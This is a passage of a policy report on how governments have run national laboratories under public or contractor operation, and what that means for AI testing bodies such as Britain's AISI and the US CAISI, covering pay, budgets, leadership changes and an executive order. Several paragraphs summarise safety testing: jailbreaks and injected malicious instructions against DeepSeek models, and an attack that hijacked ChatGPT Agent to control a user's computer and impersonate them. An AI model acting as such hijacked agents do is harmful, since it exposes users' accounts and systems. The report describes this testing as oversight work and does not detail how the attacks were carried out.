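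The Federation of American Scientists estimates that new PhDs joining AI companies often receive twice the maximum pay of most US government workers, and that senior researchers receive at least five times that maximum. The main civil-service pay cap was $195,200 a year in 2025, so a new PhD would receive about $390,000 and a senior researcher $976,000 or more. AI companies often pay partly in shares, which a government can't offer and which can create a conflict of interest for anyone who keeps them after joining the government.

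A contractor can pay its testers above the civil-service cap, but the officials who oversee it remain on government pay and need to understand the same work. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, an agency that wants to sponsor a new federally funded research centre must first show that it has enough expertise to evaluate the centre's work. Hiring a contractor reduces the number of specialists a government has to employ, but it could make those few harder to keep, because the contractor may also try to recruit them.

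Governments can make exceptions to their pay and hiring rules. US agencies can use a faster process to hire AI specialists, and Congress lets NNSA appoint some scientists and engineers outside the usual system. With special approval, an agency can pay someone in a critical post up to the salary of a cabinet secretary, which was $250,600 in 2025. In Britain, AISI has advertised technical jobs paying up to about £145,000. These exceptions narrow the pay gap but don't close it, so governments also have to offer something else, such as access to unreleased models or the chance to influence policy.

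Secondments give a government skills it could not afford to hire permanently. Under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act, agencies can borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres for two years, extendable by two more. The Act does not cover staff from ordinary companies, including AI developers. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced a separate programme, the US Tech Force, to hire about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms, with technology companies as partners. A tester on leave from a developer would bring recent experience, but should not evaluate that developer or its competitors.

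Few figures show how long AI specialists stay in government. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the typical American public-sector worker in January 2024 had been with the same employer for 6.2 years, compared with 3.5 years in the private sector. These figures cover every occupation, and public-sector workers are older on average. Among AI companies, the investment firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of recruits were still at Anthropic after two years, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. A testing body that kept recruits at OpenAI's rate would lose about a third of them within two years.

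High turnover can bring in new ideas, which is why DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, hires most programme managers for only three to five years. But these managers mainly choose and fund projects, whereas an overseer of AI tests also has to remember why earlier tests failed. At Naval Reactors, which manages the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, the director by contrast serves for at least eight years, and the organisation keeps a written history of the reasons for every technical requirement. An AI office may not be able to keep its specialists that long, but it could keep a similar record of why it built each test, how models beat it and what its staff got wrong.

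## What happened when laboratories changed owner or operator

Britain, Canada and the United States have all changed who owns or runs a national laboratory while keeping its site and mission much the same. Comparing a laboratory before and after such a change is closer to an experiment than comparing different laboratories, because a new owner or operator does not change how dangerous materials such as plutonium are. It is still a poor experiment, because no government kept an unchanged laboratory for comparison, and most changed the budget or the work at about the same time.

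### The Atomic Weapons Establishment

The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) makes and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads at two sites west of London, Aldermaston and Burghfield. The Ministry of Defence ran them itself until 1993, when it brought in a contractor, Hunting-BRAE. In 1999 it awarded a 25-year contract to AWE Management Ltd, whose owners by 2020 were Lockheed Martin (51%), Jacobs (24.5%) and Serco (24.5%). The ministry ended that contract early and took over the operating company on 1 July 2021.

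The official reason for the change, given in the Ministry of Defence's *Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) Written Ministerial Statement* (2020), was to simplify the relationship and make it easier to invest in staff and buildings. *No Go for GOCO*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that officials and AWE staff had complained for years that the arrangement was not working, and that three major building projects had gone badly.

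Mensa is a facility at Burghfield for assembling and dismantling warheads. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing infrastructure projects on nuclear-regulated sites* (2020), its forecast cost rose from £734 million in 2011 to £1,806 million in 2019, and it was running 6.3 years late. The Ministry of Defence bore the whole increase. Under the contract, the operator earned extra fees when work was delayed. The delays were partly due to the ministry postponing work to reduce that year's spending.

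The auditors also examined two projects at sites that companies own, a BAE Systems shipyard and a Rolls-Royce reactor factory. Costs there rose by 116% and 45%, so the GOCO arrangement cannot fully explain the 146% rise at Mensa. The ministry's decision to start building too early accounted for 48% of the £1.35 billion overrun across the three projects. The audit office noted that the ministry was repeating mistakes from more than 30 years earlier, when the state still ran the warhead sites. According to a UK Parliament committee report, the ministry described its past management of the nuclear programme as "fragmented and balkanised".

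The ministry paid AWE much more after the takeover, even allowing for inflation. Figures on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, show that it paid the private operator between £815 million and £994 million a year from 2010-11 to 2020-21. AWE's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) gives revenue of £2,149 million for 2024-25, nearly all of it from the ministry. Defence Industry Europe's *Britain commits £15 billion to sovereign nuclear warhead programme* (2026) reports that the government plans to spend £15 billion on warheads during the current Parliament.

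The takeover also removed most of the profit. Serco expected to make about £17 million from its share of AWE in 2020. If the other shareholders earned in proportion to their shares, the three companies made about £69 million, or 7% of what the ministry paid. AWE's fee in 2024-25 was £2.2 million, about 0.1% of its revenue. The saving is worthwhile but much smaller than the increase in the yearly budget, which was more than £1.1 billion.

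The safety record has improved since 2021, although not all of the improvement is due to the new owner. The Office for Nuclear Regulation had put both sites under enhanced attention, meaning closer scrutiny than usual. Hinman (2022), in *AWE Burghfield out of special safety measures*, reported that Burghfield returned to routine attention in April 2022 after about eight years. That was only nine months after the takeover, so some of the "sustained" improvement that the regulator praised must have begun under the contractor. Aldermaston followed in March 2025, after nearly 12 years. The regulator's *Nuclear site returns to routine regulatory attention after safety improvements* (2025) credits better leadership, internal challenge and maintenance of old facilities. A year later, the regulator rated Aldermaston's emergency arrangements amber after watching an exercise, according to its *Atomic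 Weapons Establishment Aldermaston* (2026).

Construction has not recovered as well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Delays, Deferment, and Continuous At-Sea Deterrence* puts Mensa more than seven years behind schedule and £1.36 billion over its original budget of about £0.8 billion. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Atomic Weapons Establishment Burghfield* (2026) records that the regulator was still inspecting the commissioning of Mensa's equipment in January 2026. In 2024-25 AWE met its targets for injuries and staff turnover, but its equipment was available only 62% of the time, against a target of 85%. AWE blames its failing infrastructure on past underinvestment.

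Public ownership has had mixed effects on openness too. RUSI's commentators expected more transparency because AWE would become subject to freedom-of-information law. But the ministry has since withheld the planned completion dates of several projects on security grounds, and it published no annual progress report to Parliament for 2023 or 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

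Renationalisation was a smaller legal change than the word suggests, because the ministry already owned the sites. AWE plc still employs the staff, holds the nuclear licences and works under a management and operations contract, but the ministry now owns the company. UKGI's *Atomic Weapons Establishment* describes how UK Government Investments, which manages the state's shareholdings, helped recruit a new chair and board to replace the private shareholders' oversight. AWE is now somewhere between a GOGO and a GOCO laboratory.

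### The National Physical Laboratory

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) maintains Britain's standards for measuring quantities such as time, length and mass. Its work resembles AI evaluation more than warhead production does, because other people must be able to trust its measurements.

In April 1994 the government announced that it would bring in private managers, as it was doing at other public research bodies. It invited five consortia to bid and chose Serco, according to Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament. Serco took over on 1 October 1995 under a five-year contract, which the government later renewed.

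The payment terms were very different from those at Los Alamos. Serco received no management fee, only £1.55 million at the start for one-off costs (Hansard, 1995). The government bought a programme of work from NPL at rates agreed before it awarded the contract (Hansard, 1996). Serco's profit on that work therefore depended on keeping its costs below the agreed rates. Such terms give an operator a stronger reason to save money than cost reimbursement does, but also a reason to do worse work when the customer can't judge its quality.

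NPL also had a building project that went wrong. In 1998 the government signed a separate 25-year contract with a company owned by Serco and the builder John Laing to design, build and manage new laboratories. The design was deficient, the work ran late, and the contract ended early. But the National Audit Office's *The termination of the PFI contract for the National Physical Laboratory* found that the government had protected the taxpayer from most of the cost and had kept the construction problems from affecting the quality of research. At Mensa, the ministry paid for everything. Both laboratories had private operators, so the difference in public cost came from how each construction contract shared the risk.

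In November 2012 the government decided to change how NPL was run, although there had been no scandal. In announcing the decision, the UK government (2012) called the laboratory an international leader. Ministers wanted to look at other forms of ownership and investment, and shortlisted four universities as partners. Serco stayed on during the transition under a contract extension of up to a year, according to its *National Physical Laboratory contract extension* (2014). On 1 January 2015 the business department became the owner of NPL Management Limited, the company through which Serco had run the laboratory.

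There is little evidence about results. Officials and auditors praised NPL's science a decade or more into Serco's tenure, so contractor operation doesn't seem to have ruined it. It is much harder to say whether contractor operation improved the science. The National Physical Laboratory (2022) describes evaluations that weigh the costs and benefits of Britain's measurement laboratories to the country. These help a government decide how much to spend on measurement, but they don't compare forms of ownership.

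### Splitting Britain's defence research agency

In 2001 the Ministry of Defence split its Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA) in two. About three-quarters of the staff went to a new company, QinetiQ, according to RUSI's *The Privatization of Qinetiq*. The rest became the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which is run by civil servants and kept the most sensitive work. The ministry sold a minority stake in QinetiQ to Carlyle, a private equity firm, in 2003 and floated the company on the stock market in 2006.

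The sale was meant to save DERA, which depended on the defence research budget. That budget fell by 10% in real terms between 2001 and 2005, and ministers feared that DERA would lose its skills as funding declined. The sale proceeds were also attractive, as the National Audit Office's *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007) acknowledges.

QinetiQ did find other customers. Its revenue grew by 48% between 2003 and 2007, partly because it expanded in the United States, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-Fourth Report*. The National Audit Office calculated that the government had raised £576 million after costs and still held shares worth more than £200 million, but estimated that a better-run sale in 2003 could have raised another £90 million. The ministry also took no specialist advice on the managers' incentive scheme, which left the ten most senior managers with shares worth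 £107 million, according to Personnel Today's *Ten senior managers pocketed millions from privatisation of defence technology business QinetiQ*. The ministry considered the privatisation excellent value for money, while the auditors called it "mixed".

These findings are mostly about the sale and the survival of the business. They provide little evidence on whether the ministry got better or worse technical advice, which matters more for a testing body. QinetiQ advised the ministry on buying equipment, tested that equipment, and ran the ministry's test ranges under a 25-year contract, while its growth depended increasingly on other customers. As independent adviser, it also supported the Nimrod safety reports without reading them. That happened after the split, but one failure is not enough to show that privatisation caused it.

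Dstl is the most useful precedent in this history for AI testing. Through it, the ministry kept its own scientists for work it considered too sensitive to sell, and they could also help it judge contractors' claims. A government could divide AI evaluation similarly, with civil servants running the classified tests and contractors running the routine ones. A 25-year contract would be much harder to justify, because AISI's hardest cyber tests have remained useful for only months.

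### Three operators at Los Alamos

The University of California had run Los Alamos for 62 years when the Energy Department opened the contract to competition in May 2005. Safety, security and financial problems, including those behind the 2004 shutdown, had angered Congress. The American Physical Society's newspaper reported that some staff thought the problems had been exaggerated and the competition was unnecessary (APS, 2006).

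The university won anyway, as part of a for-profit consortium, Los Alamos National Security. The university's main partner was Bechtel, a large engineering company, and the consortium beat a team from Lockheed Martin and the University of Texas. The federal official who chose the winner said its bid was technically superior and the cheapest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC Retains Contract for Los Alamos*. The new operator started in June 2006, after a transition that took about five months and cost around $13 million.

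At Los Alamos, the operator's fee changed far more than the people did. The University of California received a fixed fee of $5.8 million for its last eight months in sole charge, equivalent to about $8.7 million a year, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *FY2006 Appraisal of The University of California and Los Alamos National Laboratory*. That appraisal rated the university's mission work "Outstanding", even though the government had just made it compete for the contract. The Vindicator's *University wins contract to run Los Alamos lab* valued the new contract at $512 million over seven years. This must refer to the fee, because the Department of Energy put the contract's maximum value at about $13.4 billion including costs. The new fee was therefore about $73 million a year, roughly eight times what the university had been earning.

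Livermore had changed operators in the same way in 2007, and critics blamed the higher fees for financial strain at the weapons laboratories. The federal site manager at Livermore put the increase at about $35 million in fiscal 2011. The National Academies disagreed with the critics, because the increase was a small fraction of the laboratories' budgets and unlikely to be the main cause of the strain. That seems right about the budget, but it doesn't show whether the extra money bought better management.

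The change of operator did not prevent serious failures. The plutonium shutdown of 2013 and the burst waste drum of 2014 both happened under the consortium, whose contract could have run for 20 years but lasted 12. According to Exchange Monitor, the consortium's president, who also directed the laboratory, told staff that the laboratory's contribution to science and security was tied to the laboratory and not to its contract. Weaknesses could also stay with the laboratory, since its weak criticality controls had persisted through a change of contract.

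In June 2018 NNSA chose the nonprofit-led Triad, which took over that autumn for a lower maximum fee than the consortium's. Its yearly scores have been steady, though NNSA still finds violations at the plutonium facility. The facility has not had another pause as long as the one that began in 2013. That is encouraging, but serious accidents are rare enough that eight quiet years could be partly luck, and the budget has also grown quickly.

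According to GAO, Congress requires NNSA to report on the costs and benefits of a new laboratory contract within 30 days of awarding it or resolving a bidder's protest. The new operator has barely started work by then, so NNSA can only forecast the benefits. A second report five years later would be more useful.

### Canada's nuclear laboratories

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned corporation, used to run the country's nuclear research laboratories itself. In September 2015 it transferred its operating subsidiary, Canadian Nuclear Laboratories, to a private consortium, the Canadian National Energy Alliance. AECL kept the land, buildings, intellectual property and liabilities, and became the subsidiary's customer. The government hoped private expertise would improve the work while "containing and reducing costs and financial risks" over time (Government of Canada, *Atomic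 energy of Canada limited nuclear laboratories restructuring project*).

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada examined AECL between April 2016 and January 2017. Its *Special Examination Report* found that AECL had managed the transition well and had good corporate practices, but it also found two important weaknesses. The government had been slow to appoint board members, which AECL could not control, and the team that managed the contract still needed stronger skills after Canada had handed over the operation of its laboratories.

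Costs have since risen. Federal funding for AECL roughly quadrupled to C$1.3 billion a year between 2015-16 and 2020-21, and its liabilities grew by C$332 million, according to *To Treasury Board*, a letter from critics in the Aylmer Bulletin. A witness told the House of Commons of Canada (2026) that funding had recently risen from C$1.59 billion to C$1.95 billion in one year, while the estimated cost of decommissioning rose from C$8.7 billion to C$9.5 billion.

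These numbers come from opponents of the arrangement, and they don't prove that the contractor wasted money. The higher spending may have paid for more work, since Canada was also rebuilding its main laboratory site and cleaning up old ones, and its largest research reactor closed in 2018. Still, the government had promised to contain costs, and nobody has published an audit that separates spending on additional work from higher costs for the same work.

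Critics petitioned for such an audit before AECL signed another contract. The minister replied that the 2017 examination had covered AECL's performance under the new model and that the next was due in 2026-27. The 2017 examination did cover the new model, but only during its second year. The government went ahead without waiting for another audit. It had already picked a preferred bidder, Nuclear Laboratory Partners of Canada, after a competition that began in 2023, according to the North Renfrew Times' *AECL GoCo to face review in 2026*.

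### The contract that Britain never signed

In 2013 Philip Hammond, the British defence secretary, tried to have a contractor run Defence Equipment and Support, the ministry's purchasing agency, which employed 16,500 people and bought ships, aircraft and weapons. The agency was not a laboratory, but the attempt shows that a plan for a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) organisation can fail before it starts.

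Three consortia expressed interest, but two withdrew. One of the two, made up of CH2M Hill, WS Atkins and Serco, decided that it could not meet the government's commercial targets, according to News Sniffer's *Defence secretary abandons plan to privatise equipment procurement*. That left a group led by Bechtel. According to a November statement on Parallel Parliament (2013), ministers compared its bid with a plan to improve the agency from within. On 10 December Hammond told MPs that he was ending the competition because the risks of continuing with only one bidder were too great. The ministry had spent just under £7.4 million on the competition.

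Hammond could refuse the only bid because he could keep the agency in the public sector. *An “Arms-Length” DE&S* (Hasik, 2013) explains that the agency stayed there, with more freedom over pay and budgets and less direct control by the ministry. It was still publishing its accounts as a state body in July 2026. If a government closes its in-house team before it invites bids, the bidders will know that it no longer has this option.

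An AI testing contract might attract just as few bidders. Many of the organisations with the necessary skills build frontier models, sell services to the companies that do, or hope to. A government that excluded them all could easily be left with one candidate.

### Comparing the changes

| Change | Main reason | Results | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWE, 2021: contractor to state-owned company | Late buildings and a difficult relationship | Safety scrutiny back to routine; Mensa still late | Budget more than doubled |
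| NPL, 1995: state to contractor | Policy of using private managers | Science kept its high reputation | Failed contract for new buildings |
| NPL, 2015: contractor to state-owned company | Search for new partners and investment | Little comparable evidence | Closer ties with universities |
| DERA, 2001: split into Dstl and QinetiQ | Shrinking research budget | QinetiQ's revenue up 48% in four years | Research budget fell by 10%; expansion abroad |
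| Los Alamos, 2006: university to for-profit consortium | Safety, security and financial problems | Serious failures before and after | Maximum fee about eight times the old fee |
| Los Alamos, 2018: for-profit to nonprofit-led | Accident and a shortened contract | Steady scores; some violations continue | Budget rose quickly |
| Canada, 2015: state corporation to contractor | Private expertise and lower costs | Funding roughly quadrupled in five years | Site rebuilding and a reactor closure |

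Governments were weak customers in both the British and Canadian cases. British auditors found too little commercial expertise at the Ministry of Defence and at its contractors, and Canadian auditors wanted a stronger contract team at AECL. Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority had a similar problem when it hired a company to clean up the old Magnox power stations. The authority had underestimated the work, and it ended the contract early, in 2019. It still paid the company £143 million, or 94% of the possible fee, according to the National Audit Office's *Terminating the Magnox contract*. Taking a laboratory back from a contractor does not solve this problem by itself. RUSI's commentators doubted that the ministry was equipped to manage AWE better under a new model, because it had relied heavily on people seconded from AWE for its nuclear expertise.

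Large building projects ran late under both kinds of owner. Mensa fell behind schedule under a contractor and was still unfinished more than four years after the state took over. In the United States, where contractors run the weapons sites, the combined cost overrun on NNSA's major projects under construction grew from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion by June 2025, according to GAO's *Assessments of NNSA Major Projects* (2026).

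The handovers themselves went fairly smoothly. At AWE, NPL and the Canadian laboratories, the government moved a whole operating company, with its staff, from one owner to another. At Los Alamos, new companies took over but kept most of the workforce. Putting an AI laboratory's staff, licences and records in a separate company from the start would make it easier to replace the operator or take the laboratory back. The split of DERA was more disruptive because it divided a workforce, and the government could not easily reverse the split once investors owned most of QinetiQ.

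The timing of these changes is reason enough to be cautious about concluding from AWE that state ownership is safer, or from Canada that contractors cost more. Governments often change an arrangement after an unusually bad period, and a laboratory that has just had its worst years will probably improve somewhat whoever takes over. The cases are also harder to interpret because spending rose after changes in both directions. AWE's budget doubled after it left its contractor, and AECL's funding quadrupled after it acquired one.

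These cases show that a new owner or operator does not reliably fix a laboratory's problems, and that a well-planned handover need not do serious damage. They do not provide enough evidence to rank the arrangements. Finding out more would require taking the same measurements before and after a change. For an AI testing body, these could include how long it takes to build a new test, how many specialists leave each year, and how often an outside team that repeats a test gets a different answer. AISI and CAISI could start collecting these figures now, while civil servants still run both.

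## The British and American institutes run by civil servants

Britain and the United States announced AISI and CAISI in the same month, gave both the job of testing frontier models, and staffed both with civil servants. By November 2026, AISI was publishing detailed results and briefing the prime minister, while CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its reports. Both institutes are owned and run by their governments, so that arrangement cannot explain the difference.

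### Legal status and access to models

Neither institute was created by statute. Ministers set up AISI by administrative decision, and CAISI is a unit of NIST, within the Commerce Department. No law lists their duties, protects their directors or requires developers to hand over models.

It is unclear which department the AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to. Its GOV.UK page lists it under the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, while its own site lists it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Cabinet Office announced a senior AISI appointment in September 2026, so the institute may have moved recently, which a body without a statute can do without a vote in Parliament.

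The British government has shown little interest in making AISI a regulator. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether the institute would gain binding powers, the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

Access is voluntary in both countries. CAISI signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these provided for NIST to have access to major new models before and after release, but not for telling the public about the tests. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to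 fit the Trump administration's priorities. On paper, CAISI then had agreements with all the leading American developers. AISI has similar arrangements, including a research agreement with Google DeepMind, but Anthropic could still release Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it.

### How much money CAISI has

Published figures for CAISI's budget range from $10 million to $15 million, and estimates of its size relative to AISI's budget range from an eighth to a sixth. Separating the loan from CAISI's regular budget removes most of these differences.

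Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026. The centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government technology. The loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Counting half the loan in each year, CAISI had up to $15 million for fiscal 2026. That fiscal year ended on 30 September, so CAISI is back to about $10 million unless Congress or the Commerce Department has replaced the loan.

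Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written in the summer, puts AISI's funding at "almost six times" CAISI's, using the $15 million figure for CAISI. That implies a British budget of a little under $90 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts CAISI's funding at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies about $80 million. The two ratios imply roughly the same British budget, about £60 million to £67 million a year at October's exchange rate.

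| Amount for CAISI | What it is |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 |
| $15 million | That appropriation plus half of the two-year loan |
| $20 million | Yearly sum in the bill to put CAISI into law |
| $27 million | The administration's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate of the cost of everything the administration has asked CAISI to do |
| $850 million | What the US would spend if it matched Britain's share of total government spending |

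Gold's August CNN report, *'It feels like early COVID'*, puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30 people, which fits these budgets. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, 30 people would cost $10.5 million, slightly more than the whole appropriation, which suggests the loan was paying for nearly everything else. IFP applies the same rate to administrative staff, so the true payroll is probably somewhat lower.

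IFP's figure of $84 million falls within the range that the Federation of American Scientists' memo gave for an enlarged CAISI, but it may be too low. IFP assumed that CAISI could build most of its tests early, run them for many years and move the staff who built them to other work. AISI's hardest cyber tests have stayed useful for only months, which suggests that CAISI would need to keep those staff building new ones.

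The gap with Britain is about to widen. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports an extra £120 million for AISI in the October 2026 Budget, about twice its implied yearly spending. The effect on its annual budget depends on how many years the money has to last. AISI also funds others, including through more than £15 million in research grants, so it spends less on its own tests than its total budget.

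| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in statute | None | None, though a bill would create one |
| Yearly money | About £60–67 million before the 2026 Budget | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan |
| Staff | At least three times as many as CAISI | About 30 |
| Top technical pay | About £145,000 in advertised posts | $195,200 under the main cap, with exceptions |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
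| Public reports | Continuing | Halted in June 2026 |

Computing is a smaller part of the difference between the institutes than AISI's priority access to the British government's AI supercomputers may suggest. IFP would budget roughly $6 million a year for computing at a fully equipped CAISI, which is small compared with its wage bill but more than half of CAISI's present appropriation. Much of the heaviest computing happens on developers' own machines anyway, because developers rarely hand over their models' weights.

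### What the two institutes have found

CAISI's best-known public evaluation needed no developer's permission. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, with four American models on 19 benchmarks, and tested how easily an attacker could misuse them. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when given a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models used for comparison. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow malicious instructions inserted into the material they were working on.

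These numbers are useful for choosing a model, but they are little help in judging CAISI's independence. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the results to argue against relying on foreign AI. An unfavourable report on an American model that the administration wanted to promote would be a harder test of that independence.

AISI has also measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks. It matched each open model with closed models of similar ability and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so the gap is a rough estimate of how long defenders have to prepare once a closed model shows a dangerous ability. The estimate is rough because developers can hold a finished model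 back for months before releasing it.

Some of AISI's work is closer to social science. For a study of political persuasion published in *Science*, its researchers and their colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 models about 707 political issues, and measured how much their opinions changed. Extra training for persuasiveness raised a model's effect by up to 51%, and changing the prompt raised it by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Few government bodies could pay for an experiment on this scale, and CAISI's whole staff would struggle to run one alongside its other work.

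Developers can use findings about flaws in their safeguards more directly than an institute's other work. They describe a model's tests and risks in documents called system cards. Transformer reports that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is some evidence that AISI, the larger institute, does deeper work. But developers decide what goes into a system card, and CAISI may have reported flaws that are classified or that it agreed to keep confidential.

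CAISI has found serious flaws. In September 2025 OpenAI described two that CAISI had discovered in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's testers combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent. In about half of their attempts, they could control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The same account credited AISI with more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. CAISI's findings show that a team of about 30 can do work of this quality, though probably on fewer models and risks at a time than a larger team.

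### A director removed and an announcement deleted

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. In April it hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director. The White House removed him after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST then became acting director while continuing to run the rest of the institute.

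Experts below the director were leaving too. Transformer's article named Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, as CAISI's head of AI safety, but by August Gold was describing him as the centre's former senior technical adviser. An institute of 30 people loses much of its judgement when someone that senior leaves.

CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May and deleted the announcement a few days later. Gold's sources said the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order the President planned to sign. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies. The agreements seem to have survived, and Transformer's sources said the centre carried on testing models.

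### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. The order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a voluntary process for models with advanced cyber abilities.

The process starts with a classified benchmark that determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Three bodies are responsible for developing it: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian systems. They must consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST.

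The director of NSA then decides which models cross that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the director of CISA. The order does not include the Commerce Department in this consultation, and it never names CAISI.

A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together, and the public release can come later. Thirty days is slightly longer than the 20 business days in the EU's code, but the order sets it as a maximum.

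No one can use this process to stop a release. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release.

The Congressional Research Service noted that major developers might not take part, the criteria might leave out important models, and the window might be too short to find the risks. The order also came with no new money. It covers only cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon unless that model also had strong hacking abilities.

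The benchmark and the framework were due on 1 August. The White House completed the framework that month but had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News. In August, people at AI companies told Gold that they did not know exactly which models the government would review. Keeping the questions in a cyber benchmark secret is sensible because a developer could train a model on them, but that does not justify hiding the rules on who tests a model, for how long, and what happens afterwards.

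### The models that the government withdrew

The order promised a voluntary system, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and Fable, its two most advanced models. It let them return on 1 July. Lawfare gave these dates in an October 2026 analysis that called the overall result a licensing system in practice. According to Gold, officials worried that users could get round the models' safeguards. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its most advanced model to government-approved partners.

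A government would want its own testers for a decision like this. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the withdrawal, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Yet Transformer found that the results had little influence. It attributed the outcome to a contest between people with access to the President, including Susie Wiles, then his chief of staff; Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary; and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

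Anthropic said that the government had overreacted and that its action had no basis in technical facts. Outsiders can't settle that dispute by checking whether the tests supported the withdrawal, because in the same month the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. If the tests did support it, the government gave up its best defence.

### A new name and a new chain of command

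By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. OpenAI, which CAISI tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer might want this because a competent tester could protect it from arbitrary decisions like the one in June, and because a government test could reassure its customers.

The administration moved towards self-regulation instead. On 29 September the President signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and CAISI took its new name that autumn. The President had also asked the leading developers to accept "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that six developers had joined it. A new White House task force would implement the pact and might let the industry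 set up its own body for safety and security standards.

Control of CAISI was meanwhile shifting away from the Commerce Department. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the centre. In October the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made decisions about AI.

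The Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported on 8 November that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters thought that being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

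The supporters had a point, since CAISI's position in the Commerce Department had given it little say in June. But a tester that depends on particular officials loses its standing when they leave. Cairncross was out by 20 November, less than six weeks after Reuters' report (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). Three days later, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton, already Director of National Intelligence and the administration's AI coordinator, would run the cyber office temporarily. Wiles, who had coordinated the agencies working on AI, had also left. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* described the administration's efforts to replace that coordination.

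### Should NSA or CAISI lead?

Gold found officials divided over which agency should run the tests. Some in the administration wanted to send models through NSA, which already works with CAISI. NSA is well qualified for cyber testing because its staff know how real attackers break into defended networks, it can handle secrets, and the executive order already makes its director responsible for deciding which models are covered. A presidential memorandum of 5 June also gave its AI Security Center a role in helping companies protect their data centres and models.

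CAISI's supporters replied that it was the only agency with the right staff, and that NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate testing. Much of the industry agreed. Developers already had agreements with CAISI and saw it as their natural contact in government.

NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems to gather intelligence, which is a further reason for caution because it could have a use for the abilities it was measuring. A developer might hesitate to give NSA access to a model with its safeguards off. NSA might also prefer to keep a newly discovered flaw secret, whereas a civilian tester would want the developer to fix it.

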